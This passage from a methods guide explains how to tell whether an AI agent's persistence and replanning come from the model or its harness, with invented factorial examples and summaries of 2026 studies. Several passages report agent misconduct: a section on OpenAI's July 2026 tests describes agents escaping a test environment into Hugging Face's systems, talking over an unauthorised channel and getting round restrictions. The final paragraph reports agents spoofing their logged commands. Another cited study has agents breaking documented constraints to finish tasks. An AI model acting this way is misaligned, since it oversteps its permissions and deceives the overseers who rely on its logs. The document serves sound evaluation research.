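Vats and Golev interpret these results as three harness-specific ways of failing: Goose stops cleanly when stuck, OpenHands keeps working toward a finished answer, and OpenCode runs out of time. OpenHands differs clearly from the other two with both models. Goose and OpenCode are harder to tell apart, and OpenCode's zeros in the last column are uninformative because it had no turn limit.

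OpenCode and OpenHands had identical pass rates with both models, but swapping one for the other changed how the agents behaved when they were stuck. An experimenter who compared only pass rates would have wrongly concluded that the harness doesn't affect persistence.

### Measuring replanning instead of success

The formulas for marginal contributions and residuals also work when Φ or *v* is a measure other than success rate. A study of replanning can use the share of failures after which the agent replans, but the experimenter then has to take extra care.

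The experimenter should plant the same obstacle, such as the denied edit, in every condition and score the response to the first failure, because harnesses differ in which failures they prevent. If one harness corrects file paths before running an edit, its agents will meet fewer errors, and the remaining errors may be harder. The experimenter should also check that the failure signal reached the model in every condition, since the hung GIMP command returned no signal under PI.

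The main measure should count all replans, not only those labelled M, which the model initiated on its own. If the harness requests a new plan after every failure, every replan in that condition is labelled P, including those the model would have made anyway. Removing the request shows how many replans the model makes without it.

The measure also has to work in every condition. Fan and colleagues' tool for updating the plan records plan changes, but removing the planning component removes that record too. Coders can label both conditions in the same way if they work from the actions alone. They should see the logs in a common format that doesn't reveal the harness.

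Here is an invented result for the denied edit, with two models and the share of denials that led to a replan.

| | Minimal harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 80% |
| Model B | 20% | 80% |

Models A and B look equally good at replanning under the full harness, but A replans three times as often as B under the minimal one. The full harness adds 20 points for A and 60 for B, an interaction of 40 points. If the two harnesses differ in several components, ablations can show which one B relies on.

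Estimating an interaction precisely takes many runs. When the rates are near 50% and each cell has *n* independent runs, the standard error of the interaction is about 1/√*n*, or 10 percentage points with 100 runs per cell and 5 with 400.

The closest measure of replanning in the crossed studies is Starace's recovery rate, the share of runs with a tool error that still ended in a correct answer. On the harder questions it was 38% with the ReAct loop, 57% with the planner, actor and rater, and 51% with the planner and executor. These figures don't show that the structured harnesses made the models replan more, because the rate counts a plain retry that leads to a correct answer as a recovery, but not a good new plan that leads to a wrong one. The ReAct agents also made more than twice as many tool calls, so their errors may have come on different questions. When the rater sends work back for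 revision, the harness has prompted any recovery that follows.

However, it is feasible to classify agents' behaviour across many pairings of model and harness. Zhao and colleagues compared 21 pairings, with pass rates from 19% to 45%, and also classified the causes of failure. Misuse of information was the main cause in every pairing. *Finding the Right Fit* comes with 6,204 scored runs in a common format, which researchers could classify for replanning without running any new agents. The result would be exploratory, because there is only one run per task and no planted obstacles, but it could show which pairings deserve a proper experiment.

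### A failure to backtrack in two different agents

Attributing a *lack* of replanning to the model requires the same care. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the OpenClaw harness, had six days and $3,000 of model usage for each question. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

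The agents handled the engineering well and changed course on small matters throughout, but both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. One had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but settled on the first after five hours. When automated reviews found basic flaws, the agents added caveats to their claims instead of starting again.

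The harness might have caused this, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with the same time and budget. Nearly all the problems recurred, including the failure to backtrack, which makes a quirk of OpenClaw or Opus a less likely cause.

But the second experiment changed both the model and the harness, so if the agent had backtracked well, nobody could have said which change was responsible. The agent didn't backtrack well, and the cause could still be something both experiments shared, such as the instruction to deliver a paper by a deadline, which may discourage an agent from starting over. The experiment also covers only one project. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

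Keeping the model fixed while changing the harness gives more direct evidence about the model. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) does this for CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce published research from its code and data. Some behaviour recurred across harnesses, which suggests that it came from the model. Some failures disappeared after a swap. In one case, the new harness gave the same model enough attempts to work around a library path problem.

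To find out why the research agents didn't backtrack, an experimenter could also add a harness component that asks an agent, halfway through its project, to compare its current approach with starting again. If the agent then changed direction for good reasons, it could judge the approach but hadn't done so unprompted. If it carried on, the lack of a prompt was probably not why it hadn't backtracked.

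To measure the result, coders could use the label "insufficient backtracking" from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems. The paper applies it to agents' logs, for example where an agent declared its paper complete although its method had failed a required check and performed up to 2.47 times worse than before. Applying the label takes judgment, because reporting a negative result honestly can be the right way to finish. The agent in that example had made genuine attempts to fix the problem and disclosed the failure, so two coders might well disagree about whether it should have gone back.

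## Decide what belongs to the model when persistence was trained in

Removing a re-prompt from the harness shows how the model now behaves without it, but doesn't undo the training in which the model may have received many such messages. Developers increasingly train models inside harnesses, so a model may keep a habit that a harness once prompted, even after an experimenter removes all of the harness's supports.

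A disposition that came from a training harness can now reside in the model. Suppose a model learned to look for another route after a denial because its training harness always prompted it to. If it still does this under a minimal harness that sends no such prompt, the disposition resides in the model.

The claim that a model replans after 60% of denials under a stated harness depends only on whether the replanning now happens in the model or in the harness. The origin of the replanning matters if someone claims that it arose without anyone training for it. Knowing the origin also helps predict where else the habit will appear.

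### How training can turn a harness feature into a habit

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task several times, a checker scores the attempts, and an update makes the replies in the better attempts more likely. A common method called GRPO scores each attempt against the others at the same task:

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *r* is the attempt's reward, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive *A* makes the replies in that attempt more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. GRPO applies the same *A* to every step of an attempt (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*). *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes training software that leaves the harness's messages out of the update, so the model learns only from its own text.

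Take eight invented attempts at the task with the denied edit, in a harness that sends one re-prompt if the model stops.

| What happened after the denial | Attempts | Reward | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model found another route without a re-prompt | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| The model stopped, received a re-prompt and found another route | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| The model stopped, received a re-prompt and stopped again | 4 | 0 | −1 |

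The update makes the model more likely to find another route, with or without a re-prompt. It raises the probability of the initial stop in two attempts and lowers it in four, so stopping becomes less likely overall. After enough updates, the model may carry on before the harness would re-prompt it. Removing the re-prompt at test time would then change very little.

But the same harness could also teach the model to depend on re-prompts. If the harness had ended each run at the first stop, all six attempts with a stop would have failed, and the update would have discouraged the stop in each. Instead, two of them succeeded after a re-prompt, so the update rewarded the stop along with the recovery. Only an experiment can show which effect is stronger.

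A similar uncertainty arises when every training prompt tells the model to finish the task. The model might learn to persist always or only when told to, and the training runs can't show which, because they all include the instruction.

### Evidence that the behaviour can move

The most direct evidence comes from imitation learning, not reinforcement learning. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) built specialised harnesses for spreadsheet, app and chemistry tasks. They then ran a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, under a minimal harness. GPT-5.6 Sol privately checked each reply against guidance from the specialised harness and rewrote it where necessary. The small model's transcript contained only the accepted replies, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them.

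With the reviewer removed, the trained model had an average success rate of 44.3% under the minimal harness, up from 23.3% before training. The untrained model had reached 41.7% with the specialised harnesses attached.

One rule in the specialised harness for app tasks discouraged repeated failed calls. On 31 test tasks, the untrained model had avoided such repeats only with that harness. The trained model avoided them on 22 of the 31 with no harness code to help. A coder would correctly label these responses M, although the behaviour had started out as a rule in a harness. (The 22 may slightly overstate the effect of training. Ye and colleagues selected tasks where the untrained model had failed to show the behaviour under the minimal harness, and in fresh runs it might have shown it on a few by chance.)

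Training can also affect how long a model keeps working. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) reports on four versions of Qwen3-8B trained to imitate a stronger model's runs, which were cut off after roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. All four were tested in the same harness. Successful attempts rose from 78 at 4,000 tokens to 111 at 12,000, then levelled off, with 110 at 16,000.

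Dang and colleagues describe a progression from stopping too early, through productive recovery, to over-persistence. The evidence for over-persistence is thin. The average successful run grew from 10.8 steps to 12.7 between the two longest settings, but longer runs aren't necessarily wasteful. Successes that involved recovering from an error rose from 61 to 83 between the shortest and longest settings, but they made up about three-quarters of all successes at every setting, so the models may simply have become better at the tasks.

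### Gains that depend on the training harness

Reinforcement learning can have very different effects in different harnesses. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B separately in four coding harnesses and tested each trained version on SWE-bench Verified in the harness it was trained in.

| Harness | Solved before training | Solved after training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
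| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |

The large gain under Codex probably reflects learning to operate Codex. Xu and colleagues suggest that its tool formats were unfamiliar to the model, which solved fewer tasks in Codex than in any other harness even after training. They didn't test each trained version in the other harnesses, so we don't know whether anything the model learned in one harness transferred to another. An experimenter who found more successful recoveries after such training would have to check that the model hadn't just stopped making formatting mistakes.

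Kim and colleagues tested what happens when the tools change after training. They trained small models on household tasks in a text-based simulator, using three harnesses. The minimal harness gave each tool a one-line description. The middle one also listed the tools that would work at each step, and the richest added fuller descriptions and a note of what the agent was carrying. After training, they merged the 13 tools into five with new names and formats.

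A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO in the minimal harness then completed 2.7% of tasks, compared with 13.5% for the same model without training. With another training method, 81.2% of the minimal-harness model's calls were invalid after the change, often because it invented plausible tool names. The model trained in the richest harness wrote valid calls 95.7% of the time, and its success rate fell only from 86.9% to 69.6%.

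Kim and colleagues conclude that training with an informative harness makes models more robust. Their comparison doesn't show that all of this robustness came from training, because each model kept its harness during the test, and the richest harness was still supplying hints. A separate comparison with unchanged tools is better evidence that training has an effect. The success rate of the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO was 22.5 points lower when the richest harness was added only at test time than when the model was trained with it.

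In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found little sign that training in several harnesses produces more portable habits. They trained Qwen3-8B on runs from four harnesses. Depending on how they grouped the rewards, average success rose by 0.48 or 0.77 points in those harnesses and changed by −0.03 or +0.13 points in a fifth that the model had not trained in. The changes in the fifth harness were not statistically significant. By comparison, average success rates differed by up to 7.13 points across the four training harnesses.

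Le and colleagues' experiment is a weak test of what reinforcement learning can teach a model, because the model solved only about 2% to 9% of tasks, depending on the harness, and trained on a fixed set of old runs instead of generating new ones as it improved. The studies by Xu, Kim and Le and their colleagues all measured task success, so none shows directly that a model learned to persist on its own from a harness's re-prompts.

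### A persistent model in OpenAI's tests

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The agents ran without the system prompts and several of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

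According to OpenAI, the models rarely gave up on a task. The test set had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another through an unauthorised channel, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join these discussions.

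When the expected tools were missing or broken during training, the model sometimes got round the restrictions in ways nobody intended and was rewarded for the result. OpenAI found that such workarounds became more common over part of one training run that contributed to the research model.

A trained disposition is thus a plausible cause, but the evidence doesn't separate it from other causes. OpenAI doesn't compare the research model with a version trained without the emphasis on persistence. The rise during training concerns the methods the model used, which could change even if the model kept trying for the same length of time. Agents also had more time to turn to other methods on the unsolved tasks.

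OpenAI describes its usual prompts for testing research models as lightweight and generic, but doesn't print them. It also doesn't say whether the prompts told agents to finish, whether the harness re-prompted an agent that stopped, or whether an agent could end a run by reporting that it had found no solution. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the persistence in those runs came from the model.

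However, the harness and prompt strongly affected how much any tendency learned in training showed in the model's behavior. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its baseline with the production Codex harness and system prompt.

### Four tests for a trained disposition

If a model still replans in a harness unlike those it trained in, the disposition is less likely to depend on familiar cues. But the model may be unable to operate the new tools. In one comparison, Ye and colleagues trained the small model on GPT-5.6 Sol's runs under a specialised harness and then removed that harness. The small model kept calling tools that no longer existed, and many of its runs reached the turn limit, so it would have looked extremely persistent if judged by the number of turns.

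The experimenter should first check that the model can use the tools on tasks without obstacles, and should count invalid calls separately. Changing the harness in stages also helps, because Kim and colleagues' models coped much better when the tools had new names but kept their old functions than when several tools had been merged. Few harnesses may be unfamiliar to some models. Le and colleagues note, for example, that the developers of Kimi K3 varied the harness configuration during training.

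If a model still persists after the completion instruction is removed, its persistence doesn't depend on that instruction. Even without completion instructions or re-prompts, the models that Lee and colleagues tested in Unfinished-Bench broke rules at very different rates, and training is the obvious place to look for the cause. But removing the instruction can't show which part of the training was responsible.

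Testing an early and a late checkpoint (versions of the model saved during training), each with and without the completion instruction, can show whether persistence moved into the model. The invented figures below give the share of denials that lead to a replan.

| | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Before agent training | 20% | 60% |
| After agent training | 58% | 62% |

Training reduced the effect of the instruction from 40 points to 4. Someone testing only the final model would correctly find that it hardly needs the instruction, but couldn't tell that it did before training. Even the full table doesn't prove that the habit came from the training harness, because agent training also makes a model more capable in general. Proving that would take two training runs on the same tasks, one with the completion instruction or re-prompts and one without. People outside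 a developer can do this with small open models, but few can do it with a leading model.

The experimenter can give the model explicit permission to stop by adding a sentence such as "You may end the run at any time, whether or not the task is finished." If the model carries on anyway, that is evidence of a strong disposition to persist. If it stops sooner, as Kimi K2.5 did in ImpasseBench when it had an escalation tool and instructions for using it, that doesn't show the disposition was absent, because the model may have followed the new instruction and would persist again without it. The results should therefore include runs with and without the added sentence.

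These tests can give different results for the same model. If it replans readily in Codex but seldom in an unfamiliar harness whose tools it can use, the habit may be in the weights but need a familiar harness to trigger it. It would then be misleading to call the model persistent or to attribute the behaviour entirely to the harness. The claim should specify the harnesses in which the behaviour appeared.

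### Does the distinction matter for safety?

One objection to this work is that people are affected by the whole system. If an agent works around a restriction and does damage, the harm to the victim is the same whether a re-prompt or training kept the agent going. On this view, safety researchers should test the system that will be deployed rather than test its parts separately.

The results above support this objection. Le and colleagues found that, by their measure of difference, changing the harness altered an agent's mix of actions at least 59 times as much as reinforcement learning did. The user's behavior also matters. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave four models tasks that agents could complete only by breaking a documented constraint. Across the four models, persistence raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3%. A user who questioned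 the basis for each action brought the rate back to roughly its level without persistence, while a silent or trusting user did not. A test of the model under a minimal harness would miss both the harness and user effects.

The objection is right when the decision is whether to release a particular system. The developer should test that model with that harness, those prompts and realistic users, and a dangerous result is reason enough to act before anyone has worked out how much each part contributed.

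Models are used in more than one system. Developers run them internally with fewer safeguards, customers build their own harnesses, and anyone can put an open model into a new one. A test of OpenAI's models in the production Codex harness would have given reassuring results about that product but would have been a poor guide to what the same models would do in the July evaluations. Predicting behaviour in an untested harness requires some knowledge of what the model itself contributes and how it responds to different supports, and getting that knowledge requires results from several harnesses.

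The distinction also matters when fixing unwanted persistence. Deleting a re-prompt will help if the re-prompt causes the persistence, but may do nothing if the model learned to persist in training.

A trained habit can persist even when it doesn't serve the current task. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced an agent's task and measured how often it kept taking actions suited to the old one. Ordinary reinforcement learning increased this tendency in all three environments tested. Such an agent keeps the same means after its end has changed, unlike James's Romeo, who changes his means to reach the same end. So even when persistence survives every change of harness, the experimenter should also change the task before treating persistence as evidence of a goal.

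## Work one study from design to claim

Suppose a team wants to publish the claim "this model replans when blocked". The study below tests the claim on one model, using the denied edit and similar tasks. Its numbers are invented, but a real study would need the same calculations.

### The plan

Before the first run, the team fixes the outcome: the share of blocked runs in which the agent's next attempt takes a materially different route. A run counts as blocked once the planted denial reaches the model. Looking at files or permissions doesn't count as an attempt. A route is materially different if the one-sentence plan from before the denial no longer describes it. A retry, a corrected path and a stop all count as "no", as does a retry followed by a new plan. Counting only the next attempt is strict, but the coders then judge at most one attempt per run.

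*PREP-Eval*, a protocol for AI evaluations by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, recommends registering a plan like this in advance and justifying any later departure from it.

The team builds 200 tasks. In each one, the harness denies the obvious edit, the prompt explains that the restriction covers only that file, and at least one other route works. The harness is the minimal one described earlier, with a neutral prompt and a tool that lets the agent end the run at any time. The team varies two supports:

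- The prompt either contains a completion instruction from the start or doesn't.
- When the model replies without a tool call, the harness either sends a re-prompt or ends the run.

Each task has one blocked run in each of the four combinations, which gives 200 runs per combination and 800 in all. If the agent takes another route before it reaches the denial, the team repeats the run and reports the number of repeats for each combination. A large difference between combinations would mean that the instruction had changed which runs got blocked.

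The coders work from logs without the prompts and re-prompts, so they don't know which cell a run came from.

### The results

The table gives the share of blocked runs with a materially different route.

| | No re-prompts | Re-prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No completion instruction | 24% | 30% |
| Completion instruction | 38% | 58% |

The standard error of the difference between two cells, each with *n* independent runs, is

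√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

The standard error of the difference between the cell with neither support and the cell with both is √(0.24 × 0.76/200 + 0.58 × 0.42/200), or 4.6 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 9 points. The interaction uses all four cells, so its standard error has four terms under the square root.

| Effect | Calculation | Points | 95% margin |
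|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 38 − 24 | +14 | ±9 |
| Re-prompts only | 30 − 24 | +6 | ±9 |
| Both | 58 − 24 | +34 | ±9 |
| Interaction | 58 − 38 − 30 + 24 | +14 | ±13 |

The separate effects add up to 20 points, but the two supports together add 34. The extra 14 points are the interaction, and because of them the 34 points can't be divided fairly between the supports. Re-prompts add 6 points if the team introduces them first and 20 if it introduces them second, while the instruction adds 14 if it comes first and 28 if it comes second.

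The data don't establish that the instruction matters more than re-prompts, because the difference between the two effects is 8 points with a margin of ±9. It would be a mistake to infer a difference just because only the instruction's margin excludes zero. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes a similar error, in which researchers infer an interaction because one effect is statistically significant and another isn't, when they need to calculate the interaction directly.

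The evidence for the interaction also depends on whether effects are measured in percentage points or odds. The instruction alone multiplies the odds of a different route by 1.94, and re-prompts alone multiply them by 1.36. Together they multiply the odds by 4.37, which is 1.66 times the product of the separate effects. The 95% interval for this ratio is 0.9 to 3.0, which includes 1, the value that would indicate no interaction. The team registered percentage points as its scale, so it can report the interaction as planned, but it should mention that the result is fragile.

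### Why an interaction takes more runs

The estimate of an interaction combines the errors of four measured rates, while that of a simple effect combines two. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a study needs a standard error no larger than the effect divided by 2.8. For an effect of 14 points, the standard error can be at most 5 points. Detecting the instruction's simple effect takes about 170 runs in each of two cells, or 340 in all. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes about 350 runs in each of four cells, or 1,400 in all. With 800 runs, the team had only a 56% chance of detecting an interaction of that size.

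Interactions are also often smaller than the effects they modify. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) works through the case where the interaction is half the size of the average effect. The interaction's standard error is twice the average effect's, so estimating it with the same relative precision takes (2 × 2)², or 16, times the sample. In the invented study, the instruction adds 14 points without re-prompts and 28 with them, so the average effect is 21 points and the interaction is 14, or two-thirds of the average. Estimating the interaction therefore takes (2 × 1.5)², or nine, times as many runs as estimating the average effect.

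An underpowered study can also overestimate an effect. If the true interaction were 7 points, a study of this size would find it significant only about 18% of the time, and the significant estimates would average more than twice the true value. The confidence interval around the team's estimate of 14 points barely excludes zero, so the estimate may well be too high.

Medical researchers call this kind of experiment a factorial trial. They often use one to test several treatments in a single study or to find out whether treatments interact, according to *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*. Under their reporting checklist, *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials*, researchers should explain why they chose the design. A team studying replanning should do the same, because a sample large enough to measure the separate effects may be far too small to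 measure the interaction.

### Why 200 tasks are better than 50

The team could also have reached 200 runs per cell by running 50 tasks four times each. That would have saved work, but runs on the same task tend to resemble one another, because some tasks have an obvious second route and others have an obscure one.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction from survey research, the design effect:

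1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the correlation between runs on the same task. With *ρ* = 0.3 and four runs per task, the design effect is 1.9, so 200 runs give as much information about a cell's rate as 105 independent runs. Each added repetition helps less than the one before, and with 50 tasks the effective sample cannot exceed 50/0.3, or about 167, however many times the team runs each task.

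If each cell had its own 50 tasks, the interaction's margin would grow from ±13 to about ±18 points, and the interval would include zero. Using the same tasks in every cell avoids much of this loss of precision, because differences in difficulty largely cancel. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons for this reason. The effects themselves still vary, since re-prompts may help a lot on one task and not at all on another, and 200 tasks average out that variation better than 50 do. The margins in the table of effects don't account for pairing, so they are probably a little too wide.

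The team can calculate the interaction for each of the 200 tasks and use the spread of those values to get the standard error. It can also resample whole tasks, keeping all of a task's runs together, as Zhang and colleagues did 2,000 times in *When Agents Fail*. Another option is a mixed model, a regression that can estimate how hard each test item is. NIST, the US standards agency, tested this approach on 22 language models and found that it quantified uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods without regression.

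Treating every run as independent can make the standard error much too small. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independence. Tasks can be related in the same way. If the team had made its 200 tasks by changing the file names in 20 original services, it would have 20 clusters rather than 200. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50 clusters, because standard errors calculated from fewer tend to be too small.

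### Restarts from before the denial

To find out how much of the 24% would have happened without the denial, the team takes the 200 runs with neither support, restores each to just before the model proposed the edit, and lets the model choose again without seeing the denial. The model takes a materially different route in 15% of these restarts.

The denial therefore raised the rate by 9 points, with a margin of about ±8 points. The comparison is fair because the coders judge the model's next attempt in both cases.

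The team ran restarts only for the cell with neither support, so it can't tell whether the completion instruction makes the model more responsive to denials. If restarts with the instruction had taken the different route 29% of the time, the gap between blocked runs and restarts would still be 9 points (38 − 29). All 14 points from the instruction would then reflect a greater readiness to try other routes, whether or not anything had failed. Testing this would take another 200 restarts for each remaining cell.

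### The claim the results allow

The team could write:

> We tested one model in a minimal harness with no completion instruction, re-prompts or automatic retries. After the harness denied an edit, the model's next attempt took a materially different route in 24% of 200 runs (95% interval 18–30%). When we restarted the same runs just before the denial, the model took a different route in 15%, so the denial raised the rate by about 9 points (95% interval 1–17). Adding both a completion instruction and re-prompts raised the rate from 24% to 58%.

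The claim should also give the exact versions of the model and the harness. It covers only denied edits, not timeouts, missing packages or failed tests.

The results don't support the claim "when blocked, this model replans more often than not". The 58% rate is for the model with both supports. Without them, the rate was 24%, and the model would have taken a different route about 15% of the time anyway.

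The results also don't support the claim that re-prompts have no effect on this model. The effect of re-prompts alone could be anywhere from −3 to +15 points, and when the prompt also contained the instruction, re-prompts added 20 points (±10).

The original sentence, "this model replans when blocked", isn't strictly false. But most readers would take it to mean a rate well above 24%.

### Four common mistakes

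Each of these mistakes could have produced a more striking result from a similar study. The examples are invented.

| Mistake | Example | How it appears in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the outcome afterwards | The team reports "any different route before the run ended", which re-prompts raise from 33% to 43% | The reported outcome isn't the registered one, and its interval barely excludes zero |
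| Removing retries but leaving their budget | With automatic retries, each denied call uses 3 of the 12 allowed actions; without them, it uses 1 | The model makes more calls after the denial, and the extra new plans come late in the run |
| Comparing harnesses with different tools | Only one harness has a tool for restarting services | Most of the new routes under that harness use the extra tool |
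| Testing one model | The title refers to "language models" | There is no sign, because the data contain nothing to compare |

The 10-point increase in the first row has a margin of just over ±9, so it would count as statistically significant, but the registered outcome was 6 ± 9, which would not. The team may report both if it labels the unplanned one as exploratory. With four unrelated outcomes to choose from, chance alone would make at least one significant in 19% of studies. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for this problem across all pairs of models, including those a researcher might want to omit.

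The budget mistake is less obvious. With automatic retries, the agent in the example can make four denied calls before its run ends, compared with twelve without them. The agent may therefore find a new route more often without retries because it has more chances, and the team might conclude that retries discourage replanning. Limiting the number of the model's own calls avoids this. An outcome based on the next attempt is also less affected than one based on the whole run.

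Tool differences are hard to avoid because tools are part of the harness. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues matched tool permissions, budgets and stopping conditions but let each harness keep its own tool interfaces. For a study of replanning, the team should also check that every route it counts is possible in both harnesses, or repeat the comparison without the extra tool.

Experiments that compare harnesses often change the model or the tasks as well. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Baltes and Treude, 2026) examined 226 experiments that compared harnesses for coding agents. In 141 of them, at least one comparison changed the model or the tasks along with the harness, and 35 never changed the harness alone.

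*Harness-Bench* illustrates the risk of testing only one model. On its general tasks, the average scores of nine models varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points across seven harnesses, but those of Qwen3.8-27B varied by 39.2. Someone who had tested only Qwen would have greatly overestimated how much the harness matters to most models. Even a dozen models is a small sample for a claim about language models in general. *GYROval* reports that when an analysis clusters results by model, panels of 11 to 20 models produce false positives 8–12% of the time in tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate.

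### What to report

Published papers often leave out details another team would need to repeat an experiment. Baltes and Treude looked at 325 coding-agent experiments from 146 peer-reviewed papers. Only 15 gave the exact version of every harness, five gave the dates of the runs, and 31 shared a trace of every attempt. Language models did most of the annotation and read only the papers, so some of the missing versions may be in linked code.

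The harness version matters because harnesses change quickly. Baltes and Treude cite a comparison of 35 releases of the coding harness Qwen Code, all with the same model. The tokens used per task rose from about 391,000 to nearly 668,000, but the share of tasks solved did not increase.

Several researchers have proposed standard records of the model and harness together. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) designed a short audit form in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* because papers reported different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, and readers often couldn't find out why. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that covers several items, including tools, context, retry rules, checks and permissions. Baltes and Treude point out that the card omits the harness version, the dates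 and the cost.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) comes closest to what a replanning study needs. Its required fields include the exact harness release, the model paired with it, the stopping policy, retries and time limits. It also asks for the configuration at the start and end of each run and a record of any changes in between, since some agents can edit their own harness.

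Zhang and colleagues suggest counting how often the ranking of two models reverses between harnesses. In their test of three models under three harnesses, six of nine comparisons reversed. That is the maximum possible, but if the models had been equally good, chance alone would have produced 4.5 reversals on average. The models' scores differed by at most 5 points under any harness, so the count means little without confidence intervals.

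For a study like the invented one, a short report would include:

- the model's exact version, its reasoning and sampling settings, and the dates of the runs
- the harness's exact release, its full prompts and tools, and its rules for retries, re-prompts, limits and stopping
- whether a person, another model or nobody answered the agent's questions
- the registered plan, including the outcome and its scale, and every departure from it
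- for each cell, the number of tasks, runs started, runs blocked and runs with a different route
- the simple effects and the interaction, with intervals that account for repeated or related tasks
- the result of the restarts
- the raw requests and logs for every run

The harness should write these logs where the agent can't change them, but they may still be inaccurate. Gertler and colleagues cite an independent investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 security incident, which found that agents had shared ways to make the recorded commands differ from the ones that ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such spoofing, all of it small in scale. A team can catch some of it by comparing the logged commands with the sandbox's own record of what ran.
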